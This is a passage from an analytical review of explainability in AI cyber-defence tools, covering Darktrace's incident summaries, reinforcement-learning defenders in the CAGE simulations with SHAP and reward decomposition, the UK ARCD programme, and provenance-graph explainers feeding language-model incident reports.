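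Cyber AI Analyst may rate incidents through a different process than the one it uses to write their summaries. ITPro's *Darktrace unveils tailored AI models with a twist for its cybersecurity agent* reports that neural networks help it predict which incidents will become serious and rank them accordingly. A summary could describe every event correctly without explaining why the incident ranked first.

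Darktrace has argued against using generative AI for investigation and threat detection, where results "can deeply matter", though it accepts the technology for low-stakes summaries. Keeping generative AI out of investigations lowers the risk of invented events. However, in its 2026 announcement, Darktrace lists large language models among the techniques in its platform and does not specify whether they write the incident summaries.

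### The Auto-Color intrusion

*Auto-Color Backdoor*, by the Darktrace analysts Rayner and Finn (2025), is the vendor's account of an attack on a US chemicals company. On 24 April 2025, the software company SAP disclosed a flaw in its application server, NetWeaver, that lets outsiders upload files and possibly take over the machine.

| Time | What happened | Response in Rayner and Finn's account |
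|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Outside connections probe the vulnerable upload page on an internet-facing server | None |
| 27 April, early hours | An attacker exploits the flaw, and the server looks up a domain used for testing exploits | Darktrace enforces the pattern of life for 30 minutes |
| About 10 hours later | The server downloads a script, then contacts a platform that attackers use to control machines | None at this point |
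| 28 April | The server downloads Auto-Color, malware that gives an attacker remote control | Darktrace's analysts investigate and extend all earlier actions by 24 hours |
| Over a six-hour period | Auto-Color tries to reach its operator | Darktrace blocks the connections |

The first action followed the domain lookup. Attackers use such domains to check whether an exploit has worked, or to smuggle data out inside the lookups. Security testers use them too, so an analyst would want to ask whether the company had ordered a test that night. A test is less likely to fully explain the activity, though, because the wording of the upload request just before the lookup is a sign of this exploit.

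Little of this reasoning depends on the baseline. The alert for the lookup was labelled "Possible Tunnelling to Bin Services", which names a known technique, and an analyst could check the upload request against public descriptions of the flaw. Analysts tend to prefer concrete indicators like these. The baseline mattered more for the response, because it determined what the server could still do for those 30 minutes. Rayner and Finn don't list the permitted connections or give times for most of the seven files that reached the server, so a reader can't tell how tight the restriction was.

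The 30-minute action had expired long before the script arrived, and Rayner and Finn say their analysts received an alert only on 28 April. Hackread's *SAP NetWeaver Vulnerability Used in Auto-Color Malware Attack on US Firm* dates the action itself to 28 April, the day the malware arrived, instead of a day earlier. Rayner and Finn's order of events is probably more reliable, since Hackread was reporting their findings. Whichever date is right, the human analysts' extension of the action kept the later connections blocked. This probably prevented real damage, because Auto-Color goes dormant if it can't reach its operator.

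Kelly describes a case that ended worse, in which attackers entered a healthcare organisation's network in October 2025 and used tools that an administrator might also use, such as Chrome Remote Desktop. In late December they sent more than 80 gigabytes of data to an outside storage service. Darktrace's software blocked suspicious connections, but the attack continued once the blocks expired, and in January 2026 the attackers encrypted the organisation's data. Kelly attributes such outcomes to expiring actions and security teams that can't respond quickly enough. Better explanations would help only if the customer's analysts had read the existing ones and found them unconvincing, and Kelly doesn't report whether that happened or the analysts never got to them.

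### Permission in stages

Customers can start in Human Confirmation mode, in which the software proposes a response and a person has to approve it. A promotional article in IT Brief New Zealand presents this as a way for a team to see what the software would do before trusting it to act alone. According to Darktrace's product page, many organisations begin in this mode and switch to full autonomy "within weeks". Customers can also limit autonomy to certain times, devices or events.

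Waiting for approval can delay the response to an attack. Darktrace's *To Be XOR Not to Be* describes an infection at a customer that used confirmation mode. It happened in the early hours, when there was probably nobody around to approve the proposed actions. In Darktrace's *Stop the Clock*, another customer in the same mode didn't approve the software's actions either. Darktrace claims that autonomy would have entirely prevented the first infection. It can't prove this and has an obvious interest in saying so, but the delay was real. A customer could avoid much of this delay by allowing autonomy at night and requiring approval during the day.

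Other vendors recommend a similar progression. Aaron Bugal, a field chief information security officer at Sophos, told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. He says teams should check both the classification and the action in completed investigations. He also concedes that a precautionary restriction may interrupt legitimate work, and wants people to be able to stop any action that could disrupt essential systems.

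### Does the trust come from explanations or from a track record?

Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, written by someone at Exaforce, which sells AI for SOCs, says that teams extend the software's permissions as it builds a record of accurate findings, which they can check because it shows its evidence. In one example, suspicious activity on a customer's cloud account came from the internet address of a shared employee workspace, which the customer could quickly confirm. An anomaly explanation should help analysts find innocent causes like this. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, Splunk's field chief technology officer puts more weight on familiarity, along with visible reasoning and the ability to step in. Both articles are opinions from people who sell the products, and neither tests one source of trust against the other.

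On Darktrace's product page, an executive at the New Jersey State Bar Association recalls that it took "a little while" to win the team's trust, which suggests that the trust came from experience. A manager at Hauraki District Council instead credits "specific isolation with context" for faster responses. Darktrace selected both quotations, and neither mentions a wrong action. The page also reports that one US municipality saved 4,316 hours because the software responded to 58% of its incidents, but it doesn't report how often the software blocks legitimate activity by mistake.

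A few weeks of confirmation mode may not give a team many proposals to judge the system by. If the team checks *n* proposals and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 60 error-free proposals, the rate could still be as high as 5%, and the team would need about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%.

The team also has to verify at least some of the proposals independently, for example by calling the laptop's owner or examining the machine. If Ruth approves all 60 because the summaries sound sensible, the record will show 60 correct proposals, however many were actually correct. Bugal's review of completed cases comes closer to independent verification than a count of approvals does.

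Even a sound record covers only the conditions in which the team collected it. A trial in spring won't include the end of the accountant's financial year, when the laptop may upload ten times its usual volume at midnight. If the software blocks that upload, its spring record gives Omar a reason to uphold the block, but a graph of the same week last year might give him a better reason to reverse it.

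## Reinforcement-learning defenders that explain each action

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers use this method to build defenders that choose every step of a response, from watching the network to wiping a compromised server. These defenders need a great many attacks to learn from, and nobody can stage those on a network in use, so researchers train them in simulations. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, write that they know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way. Explanations of these defenders' actions are also at the research stage, and their audience so far seems to have been mostly researchers.

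### How a defender learns

Much of this research uses CybORG, the simulator for a series of competitions called the CAGE Challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, which is set on the network of a fictional factory. The attacker starts with control of one user's computer and tries to reach the operational server, which keeps the factory running. At each step, the defender and the attacker each take one action.

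The defender sees only part of what is happening on the network. In the version that Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) used in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, it observes 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines. Two of the four bits show the activity detected on the machine (none, a scan or an exploit), and the other two show the attacker's apparent access (none, user or administrator).

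| Action | Effect | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Nothing | None |
| Monitor | Checks the whole network broadly | Little detail |
| Analyse | Examines one machine closely | One machine at a time |
| Decoy (eight kinds) | Sets up a fake service that slows the attacker down | Some kinds don't work on some machines |
| Remove | Throws the attacker off a machine | Fails if the attacker has administrator access |
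| Restore | Returns a machine to a clean state, whatever access the attacker has | Disrupts the machine and costs a point |

Apart from Sleep and Monitor, each action needs a target machine, which gives the defender 145 options in total. After every step it receives the reward

R = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10D

where H is the number of ordinary computers on which the attacker has administrator access and S is the number of servers. B is 1 if the defender has just used Restore, and D is 1 if the attacker has just disrupted the operational server. The 1 subtracted from H allows for the attacker's starting computer, which the defender can't clean. The best possible reward is zero, so the defender can only limit its losses.

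Training adjusts the defender to maximise its total reward over a whole attack. Later rewards usually count slightly less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a loss 50 steps away still has about 60% of the weight of an immediate one. Training produces a policy, here a neural network that takes an observation and gives a probability for each action.

### Why an action is harder to explain than an alert

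Vyas and colleagues distinguish single-step responses, which are chosen only for their short-term outcome, from sequential ones, which are also chosen for their later effects. A detector flags a file based on the file itself, but a sequential defender may restore a computer because of what it predicts will happen on another machine.

Suppose five steps remain and the attacker has administrator access to an ordinary computer. The defender loses 0.1 points a step, or 0.5 in total, by leaving the attacker there, and 1 point by using Restore, so it should do nothing. But if leaving the attacker there also creates a 20% chance of one disruption of the operational server, the expected loss rises by 2 points to 2.5, and Restore becomes the better choice. The defender's main reason for acting is then to prevent a disruption that hasn't happened, so an analyst won't find it in the logs.

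The reason for an action may also be an earlier event. If the defender has just tried Remove and it failed, the attacker probably has administrator access, so Restore makes sense. An explanation based only on the machine's current state could omit the failed attempt.

Many defenders also draw each action at random from the probabilities their policy assigns. Rice and colleagues studied KEEP, a leading defender in the fourth CAGE Challenge, and attributed 88.9% of the variation in its results between attacks to its own random draws. If a policy gives Restore a probability of 60% and Remove 30%, an accurate explanation of a Restore must include the 40% chance that the defender would have chosen another action.

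### Dividing the credit among observations

SHAP, one of the common methods of feature attribution, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. The players here are the observations and the payoff is the model's output, such as the probability of Restore. The credit for observation *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

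where the sum runs over every set S of observations that does not contain *i*.

- n is the number of observations and |S| is the number in the set S.
- v(S) is the model's average output when it knows only the observations in S and typical values fill in the rest.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the output when the model also learns *i*.
- The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the observations in S come before *i*.

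SHAP scores each observation by how much the output changes when that observation is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the observations one at a time.

In an invented example, a defender has just restored a server. Three observations are relevant to the decision: the attacker appears to have administrator access (A), the attacker scanned the server earlier (C), and the defender's previous action, an attempt to remove the attacker, failed (F).

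| What the model knows | Probability of Restore |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| A | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 |
| F | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| A and F | 0.80 |
| C and F | 0.20 |
| A, C and F | 0.90 |

With three observations the weights are 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it holds one observation, and 1/3 when it holds two. The credit for the failed removal is therefore

φ(F) = ⅓(0.10 − 0.10) + ⅙(0.80 − 0.50) + ⅙(0.20 − 0.20) + ⅓(0.90 − 0.60) = 0.15

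The same calculation gives 0.55 for administrator access and 0.10 for the scan. The three credits add up to 0.80, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The failed removal has no effect by itself but adds 0.30 when the model's input also includes the administrator access, and the Shapley value splits that 0.30 equally between the two.

The table shows that without administrator access, the probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.20. That is a drop of 0.70, not the 0.55 assigned to administrator access. An analyst who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs a counterfactual explanation rather than these numbers.

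The credits also describe only how observations affect the model's choice, not what caused the events on the network. Even that description is approximate, because it depends on which typical values replace the observations SHAP leaves out. If a faulty sensor had falsely reported the administrator access, the model would have received the same observations and SHAP would have produced the same credits, even though restoring the server would have been a mistake. The credits alone therefore can't help an analyst tell a correct Restore from a mistaken one that followed identical observations, but they can help the analyst decide which observation to verify first.

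Finally, the credits leave out the defender's plan. They divide responsibility among things the defender has already observed, so the expected attack on the operational server in the earlier example would not appear in the list.

Calculating an exact value for every bit is also impractical. Three observations form only 8 sets, but 52 bits form about 4.5 quadrillion, so software has to estimate the values or group the bits.

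### Foley and colleagues' defender

Foley and colleagues applied SHAP to a defender for the second CAGE Challenge. The challenge has two active attackers. B-line has the network's layout in advance and heads straight for the operational server, while Meander explores the network one section at a time. The defender has two subagents, each a specialised policy trained against one attacker, and a controller that chooses which subagent defends.

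The specialists do badly against the wrong attacker. One trained against B-line averaged −12.95 points over 100 steps against B-line and −269.64 against Meander. The controller's choice of specialist therefore matters a great deal, and it chooses only once, at the fourth step. Foley and colleagues built two versions of the controller. One learns which attacker usually produces each sequence of early observations. The other identifies the attacker as Meander if it scans two different machines within the first four steps. Both identified the attacker correctly in every test, whereas an earlier controller recognised B-line 76.8% of the time and never recognised Meander.

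The written rule fully and faithfully explains the controller's choice, and an analyst reviewing a later action would need that explanation. If the controller chose the wrong specialist at step 4, a strange Restore at step 60 would result from that mistake, but SHAP scores for the specialist's observations at step 60 wouldn't reveal it.

Together, the new controllers and specialists improved the best average over 100 steps from the earlier defender's −18.49 to −13.00 against B-line, and from −47.60 to −17.30 against Meander.

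To find out what the specialists relied on, Foley and colleagues withheld one kind of information at a time and measured the loss in performance. The Meander specialist's average score fell from −17.71 to −781.23 without the bits for the attacker's access, and to −44.70 without the bits for scans. SHAP also ranked access first and scans second.

The two methods' results match less closely for the third kind of information, which is whether the B-line specialists' last action succeeded. SHAP ranked it lowest, yet withholding it made the average loss two to three times as large. A small influence on single choices may build up over 100 steps, or the information may matter only in rare situations such as a failed removal. In either case, an observation with a low SHAP score for one action can still be important to the defence as a whole.

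Foley and colleagues wanted to check that the defender protects the network rather than earning its reward in some unintended way. They conclude from the SHAP scores that the agents "are aware" they need to remove attackers. The scores support only the narrower claim that the policy's output depends heavily on the attacker's access. A defender that restored every machine at the first sign of trouble could produce the same ranking.

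No analyst saw these explanations, and Foley and colleagues describe explainability as an aid to researchers. Their work is best seen as an early step. Defenders that explain their actions have remained uncommon since, and *DeepXplain* (2026) still describes explainable reinforcement learning for cyber defence as limited.

### Checking actions against the true state

In a simulator, unlike on a real network, researchers can look up whether an attacker was really there. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, did this for two of the best entries in the second challenge, one from a team called Cardiffuni and the other from Foley's team, Mindrake. Mindrake's entry may differ from the agent in the 2022 paper.

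Claypoole and colleagues recorded the true state of every machine before and after each action. The defenders used roughly 65–70% of their Restores on machines where the attacker had only user access, and where Remove would have worked just as well without the penalty. Some of these Restores may have been sensible precautions, since the defenders didn't know the true state. Still, Claypoole and colleagues call an immediate Restore "often an overkill response". An analyst would want to know about this pattern because each unnecessary Restore on a real network interrupts someone's work.

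They also found that the entries had similar scores but different strategies. Mindrake relied on decoys, while Cardiffuni mostly analysed machines and tried to remove the attacker. An analyst who knows only that a defender scored well in the competition can therefore predict little about what it will do next.

Rice and colleagues show how much the results depend on the standard of correctness. By KEEP's own criterion, which is based on the evidence that the defender's observations retain, 45.6% of its recovery actions were correct, compared with 65.2% for a simple scripted rule. The figures change if the standard is the true state of the network. An analyst faces the same choice of standard, because a Restore can be reasonable on the evidence and still prove unnecessary.

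The fourth challenge also has a flaw that affects anyone who wants to overrule a defender. Actions take time, and a Restore lasts five steps. If another instruction arrives while the defender is busy, the simulator discards it without an error message and records a Sleep. Rice and colleagues used a script as the supervisor, and it ordered a Restore when it found an attacker on a machine. In tests against an especially destructive attacker, only 60.5% of the script's orders to KEEP and 35.8% of its orders to a second defender took effect. When the script waited until the defender was idle, about 99% of its orders to each took effect.

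A person in the script's place might have thought that the defender was ignoring orders. Any explanation of a sequence of actions has to distinguish between what the policy proposed, what the supervisor ordered and what the software carried out.

### An explanation score that helps decide who acts

All the explanations described so far come after the decision. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes C-MADF, a system in which a score for the explanation helps determine whether the software may act alone.

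C-MADF analyses past logs to estimate which events cause which others. It uses these estimates to build a map of permitted steps, which prevents it from going straight from a first alert to declaring the threat over without collecting evidence. Two learned policies then each propose one of the permitted actions. The "Blue Team" policy earns most of its reward by stopping threats. The "Red Team" policy earns reward by opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence; despite its name, it doesn't play the attacker. If the Blue Team proposes isolating the accountant's laptop, the Red Team might propose checking the login history first.

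C-MADF then calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS) between 0 and 1:

ETS = w₁ × Clarity + w₂ × Completeness + w₃ × Confidence

The weights add up to 1. Clarity is higher when a few observations receive most of the credit for the action and when small changes in the data don't alter the ranking of actions. Completeness is higher when the system has encountered many similar situations before and when the credit covers a variety of observations. Confidence is higher when the preferred action stands out and the two policies agree.

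C-MADF may act without approval when the score is high, and it gathers more evidence when the score is middling. If the score is low or the policies disagree strongly, it passes the case to a person, along with the competing hypotheses, the evidence, counterfactuals and a risk assessment.

None of this measures whether a person understands the explanation. One part of Clarity is 1 − H ÷ log d, where H is the entropy of the credits (a measure of how evenly they are spread) and d is the number of observations. In the earlier example, administrator access had 69% of the credit, the failed removal 19% and the scan 12%, which gives a value of about 0.24. If a single observation had all the credit, the value would be 1, so a decision based entirely on one false alert would get the highest possible value. Completeness counters this by rewarding variety, and Zhang and colleagues tune the weights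 so that the total score tracks a measure of reliability based partly on whether the action was correct.

The published procedure also executes or simulates the action one line before it computes the score. The score can therefore be used to prevent a wrong isolation only if the action was simulated, because once the isolation has been executed, the score can only be used to decide whether someone reviews it.

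Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of network traffic recorded in a laboratory. The system classified each record as an attack or benign, and the researchers averaged its results over three runs.

| Version | Precision | Attacks caught | Benign records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full C-MADF | 99.7% | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Without the causal model | 90.3% | 95.9% | 59.4% |
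| Without the Red Team | 96.3% | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| Without the Blue Team | 95.7% | 97.2% | 25.1% |
| Best of three other detectors | 98.5% | 94.1% | 8.4% |

The causal model and the second policy both seem to prevent many false alarms. However, the 99.7% precision depends on the dataset having about six attacks for every benign record, a ratio inferred from the other figures in the table. On a network with one attack per 1,000 benign records, the same detection rates would give a precision of about 5%, or about 19 false alarms for each real attack caught.

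The records were also fixed in advance, so isolating a machine could not change what the attacker did next. The test therefore measured detection rather than a sequence of defensive actions.

There is less evidence for the score itself. Zhang and colleagues report that scores tend to be high when the evidence is strong and the policies agree, but the score is calculated partly from that agreement, so part of the relationship is guaranteed. They didn't test a version without the score, and they don't report how many cases were sent to a person because of it or whether those were the cases the system got wrong.

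No analysts took part in the study, and Zhang and colleagues leave measurements such as decision time and override frequency to future work. Using the score to send doubtful cases to a person might reduce over-reliance, but it could also increase it if analysts assume that any action the system took alone had a good explanation.

### The UK programme's explanations for different users

The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives more weight to the needs of human users. Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that managed the development of concepts, describes ARCD in *AI Decision Making* (2022) as a four-year programme that was due to finish in March 2025 and aimed for "Full Auto" cyber defence on military platforms. According to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, QinetiQ independently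 evaluated the demonstration agents in a simulator called PrimAITE, then tested the best one in a more realistic environment. The research has continued with *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a study of better ways to train and evaluate defenders in abstract simulations, which acknowledges support from Dstl and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) gives the goal of the defence-funded research as fully autonomous defence with less need for human intervention. Such an agent would still need to explain its actions, because somebody has to approve it before deployment and examine what it did after an incident. In *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, a poster on the programme's explanation research, Revell (2023) argues that these users need different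 things from an explanation.

One project divided explanations into what happened, when, where, why and how. Analysts need a dashboard to use these explanations, although machine-learning researchers can work with abstract mathematical output. The project's dashboard shows the agent's actions on a diagram of the network, with one view for following them step by step and another for reviewing them afterwards. Revell reports that the two views need different designs. This fits the analyst's situation, since someone reviewing a containment the next morning already knows how the attack developed, unlike someone supervising the defender during the attack.

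To explain why the defender chose an action, the project used scenario replay, Shapley values and reward decomposition. Reward decomposition splits the defender's expected total reward into its components, which supplies some of what SHAP leaves out. In the earlier example with five steps left, it would show an expected loss of 0.5 points from the attacker's presence and 2 from a possible disruption of the operational server, against a penalty of 1 for Restore. An analyst could see that the possible disruption is the main reason to restore and could question the 20% chance behind it. These figures are still the defender's own estimates, so the explanation would be clear even if the defender modelled the attacker poorly and chose a bad plan.

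Revell writes that "anecdotal and user-based evaluations" of this project's explanations showed a need for visual explanations of context and remedial actions alongside the technical ones. The poster doesn't specify how many people took part, whether they were working analysts, or whether the explanations helped them judge the agent's actions better. The evaluations therefore show what users asked for, but not whether the explanations earned appropriate trust. Revell also warns evaluators to separate the quality of an explanation from the agent's performance, since a user may rate a good explanation poorly because the agent made a poor decision.

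Another ARCD project, which had the reverse problem, built a model for detecting malicious insiders that combines a neural network with logical rules, with an interface for querying individual cases and rules. Revell calls the interface clear and user-friendly, but the model performed poorly, partly because malicious and ordinary users behaved alike. Users could therefore have liked the system's explanations and still been wrong to follow its decisions.

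Elsewhere in the programme, one team extracted the activity of individual neurons to work out how the agent represented the network, and recommended adding descriptions in ordinary language. Another trained a model to predict which user a simulated attacker was targeting. Such a prediction could help an analyst decide whether to extend a containment, but Revell reports no test of this with analysts. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) also explains simulated attackers rather than defenders.

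Detailed explanations can also help an attacker. Another ARCD project studied inversion attacks, in which an attacker uses a model's explanations to reconstruct the data it learned from. On a military network, that data might reveal how the network normally operates. The project disguised some of the information and added noise, which increased the attacker's reconstruction error by an average of 32.96% in provisional results. Revell doesn't report whether the altered explanations were still useful to the people defending the network.

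## Evidence graphs and incident reports written by language models

SHAP scores can show that a defender relied on a sign of administrator access, but not how the attacker got that access or what happened next. A provenance graph can supply that history because it records how programs, files and network connections acted on one another. Researchers at Technische Universität Chemnitz have built a defender that works from such graphs, added explanations of its actions, and used a language model to turn the explanations into incident reports. The reports are much easier to read than the graphs, but each step between the decision and the text can introduce an error.

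### From log entries to a graph

Operating systems can log each time a program starts another program, opens a file or contacts another machine. A provenance graph represents every program, file and connection as a node and every event as an edge, an arrow with a time attached. On the accountant's laptop, one path might run from the mail program to a script, then to a downloaded file, then to an unfamiliar address. The graph connects these events directly, even though their log entries could be thousands of lines apart.

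An arrow in an evidence graph shows that one thing acted on another, but it doesn't establish that the action was part of an attack. For example, a web server may start a command shell because an attacker controls it or because an administrator configured it to do so.

Many detectors analyse these graphs with a graph neural network, a model that describes each node partly by its neighbours. One of them, KAIROS, learns to predict the type of each event (such as a read, a write or the start of a program) from the history of the nodes involved. A poor prediction raises the event's anomaly score. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) ran KAIROS on logs of a 2018 attack from a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 scored above the threshold.

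KAIROS groups such events into a smaller attack graph, but the analyst still has to work out which events led to the alert. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) compares nine earlier graph-based detectors and finds that only one, OCR-APT, produces a narrative an analyst could read.

### Finding the edges that matter

*GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced a method for finding the part of a graph that most affects a model's output. It looks for a small subgraph G′ that maximises the mutual information

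MI(Y, G′) = H(Y) − H(Y | G′)

where Y is the model's prediction and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant once training has finished, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the model least uncertain.

Suppose a model gives the accountant's laptop a 95% chance of being under attack. If the model receives only the path from the script to the unfamiliar address, it still gives 90%, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it receives only the edges from a nightly backup, it gives 60%, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. GNNExplainer would choose the first subgraph because its entropy is lower. Entropy is also low when the model confidently predicts "harmless", so in practice the software also has to look for a subgraph that reproduces the model's original prediction.

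As with exact Shapley values, trying every combination is impractical, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that penalties push a few weights towards 1 and many towards 0.

The edges GNNExplainer chooses are enough to produce the prediction, a property that *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls sufficiency, but they may not be necessary for it. If an attacker stole passwords in two ways and either would have triggered the alarm, GNNExplainer might highlight only one. An analyst who found an innocent reason for that one could wrongly conclude that the alarm was false.

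Dhanuka and Rastogi also tested necessity. Their system, PROVEX, applies GNNExplainer and two other explainers to alerts from KAIROS. In the recorded attack, a web server (nginx) started a command shell (bash), which then used a file in a temporary folder and contacted an outside address. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed one edge at a time and reran the detector.

| Edge removed | Importance score | Change in anomaly score | Alert still raised? |
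|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell uses temporary file | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell contacts outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Login service writes to log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Scheduler uses temporary folder | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

This is close to a counterfactual explanation, because it shows that KAIROS would not have raised an alert if the web server had not started the shell. GNNExplainer also performed well, since removing the edges it highlighted lowered the model's output by 0.82, while keeping only those edges lowered it by just 0.15.

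The evidence comes from one attack on one server, though. Dhanuka and Rastogi also noticed that slightly different starting values could make an explainer select different edges, so an analyst who requested the same explanation twice might get different answers. They built the third explainer partly to address this, but they leave properly measuring stability to future work.

PROVEX claims in its subtitle to enhance analysts' trust, but the support is informal feedback from peers, and a study with analysts is left to future work. One of the paper's cases shows why more trust isn't always better. After the attack, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless maintenance, and the explanation correctly highlighted the events the model had treated as unusual. An analyst might recognise the maintenance and dismiss the alert, but might also take the highlighted edges as proof of an attack. A faithful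 explanation would then increase over-reliance.

### Explaining the defender's action

PROVEX explains alerts, and DeepXplain also explains how an autonomous defender responded to them. DeepXplain extends the defender described in *DeepStage* (2026), which learned its responses through reinforcement learning. At each step, one neural network condenses the provenance graph into a list of numbers. A second network uses the sequence of these lists to estimate which stage the attack has reached, such as initial compromise or data theft. The defender's policy then chooses an action based on a "belief state", a set of numbers that summarises what the defender has observed and done so far.

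*DeepXplain* adds three kinds of explanation.

| Kind | How the software calculates it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | GNNExplainer finds the subgraph that keeps the estimated stage most probable | The programs, files and connections behind the estimate |
| Temporal | It measures how much the stage's probability would change if the graph at an earlier step changed slightly | The moments that mattered most |
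| Policy-level | It measures how much the action's probability would change if one number in the belief state changed slightly | The parts of the belief state that drove the action |

An analyst can compare the first two with the logs. The third is harder to use because the numbers in a belief state come from training and may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. So the reason for isolating a laptop instead of resetting a password is still the hardest part of the explanation to understand.

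DeepXplain also uses the explanations to train the defender. Training maximises

J = J(defence) − 0.1 × L + 0.05 × C

where J(defence) is the ordinary reward. L is larger when the policy relies on features other than those the structural explanation and stage estimate point to. C is a confidence score for the explanation:

C = 0.4 × completeness + 0.2 × concentration in time + 0.4 × agreement with the policy

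PROVEX explains its detector's decisions without changing the detector. DeepXplain instead changes the defender so that its decisions fit the explanations better, which could make the explanations more faithful.

The researchers compared DeepXplain with the earlier defender in a test network with four zones, averaging over ten runs of automated attacks.

| Measure | Explanations added afterwards | Explanations used in training |
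|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped before a critical stage | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy of the estimated stage (F1 score) | 0.887 | 0.915 |
| Explanation confidence (C) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Fidelity | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Share of the graph in the explanation | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The rise in C is weak evidence, since training rewarded the defender for a high C. Completeness should be about 0.9 or more regardless of the evidence, because the software keeps enough nodes to cover at least 90% of the total importance. Concentration in time favours attacks with a few decisive moments, but an explanation of a slow intrusion may need to cover many small steps.

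Fidelity measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted parts are missing. Training didn't directly reward fidelity, so its rise from 0.62 to 0.79 is better evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

None of these measures covers appropriate trust. The percentage of attacks stopped leaves out healthy machines that the defender isolated by mistake, and no analysts saw the explanations. Ndichu and colleagues find the same gap in representative studies that connect alerts into attack stories, including those that use provenance graphs. These studies rely overwhelmingly on public benchmarks or simulations.

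### From evidence to an incident report

*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) adds a language model and uses four steps to produce a report with a summary, a timeline and a reason for the defender's action.

1. Ordinary code converts DeepXplain's output into text fields for the stage, the times, the events and the action. An edge becomes a short statement of the form "program, accessed, file".
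2. The software puts these fields into a prompt, with instructions to make no claim that the fields don't support.
3. The language model writes the report. The prompt includes the probability of the estimated stage, so that the model uses cautious wording when it is low.
4. A checking module splits the report into single claims and compares each with the evidence. If too few match, the language model writes the report again.

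The faithfulness score is

F = claims that match the evidence ÷ all claims in the report

and a report passes if F is at least 0.8. A second score gives the share of events in the timeline whose times match the evidence. Phan and colleagues also define a training objective that combines faithfulness with brevity, but the tested version only approximates it through prompts and checks, using an existing model, LLaMA-2-13B.

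In DeepFaith's worked example, an attacker on a workstation runs a script that reads /etc/shadow, the file where Linux keeps scrambled passwords. The attacker then uses stolen credentials to run commands on a database server. The defender estimates a 78% chance that the attacker is moving between machines and decides to isolate the workstation from the network. DeepFaith's evidence is the path from the script to the server, two key times (10:32:15 and 10:33:02) and a rationale for the action.

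An analyst could check that path quickly. The rationale is less helpful because, as described in the example, it only recommends isolation without giving a reason. Phan and colleagues don't explain how the software turns sensitivities to numbers in the belief state into a written reason. Cautious wording helps only if the 78% is calibrated, which they didn't test.

The example report passes with a score of 0.83, which could mean that 5 of its 6 claims are supported. The analyst would then receive one unsupported claim, and Phan and colleagues don't describe a way to mark it.

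They compared DeepFaith with three alternatives.

| Method | Claims with support | Rate of invented events | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 72% | 5.2% | 120 |
| Language model alone | 68% | 21.4% | 180 |
| Language model told to reason step by step | 75% | 15.8% | 200 |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% | 130 |

DeepFaith also matched 88% of event times to the evidence, compared with 60% for the language model alone. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, so the improvement seems to come from the structured evidence and the checks. Smaller models scored nearly as well, from 0.84 to 0.90. A SOC could therefore run such a system on its own hardware without sending its logs elsewhere.

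Even at 92%, a report with ten claims has a 57% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, assuming errors are independent. The checking module also rejects low-scoring output using the same score that Phan and colleagues use to grade the finished reports, which raises the result by design. This effect is fairly small, since DeepFaith still scored 0.86 without the check.

The template copies its contents straight from the evidence, yet 28% of its claims count as unsupported. Its rate of invented events is only 5.2%, although Phan and colleagues define the two errors in almost the same way. The two rates may have different denominators, or the matching procedure may reject some true statements because of their wording. A person reading a sample of reports could have settled this, but the evaluation was entirely automatic.

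### Which errors a check can catch

DeepFaith's score measures whether a report matches DeepXplain's evidence. The report is faithful to the decision only if that evidence also reflects what made the defender act, and the evidence has its own errors. The table shows how much checking each claim would help with the main ways a fluent report can mislead.

| Error | Example | Would the check catch it? |
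|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | The report describes stolen payroll files that appear nowhere in the graph | Usually |
| Omission | The report leaves out a second compromised machine | No, because F counts only the claims made |
| Rationalisation | The report gives a sensible reason that played no part in the decision | Only if the evidence shows what did drive the decision |
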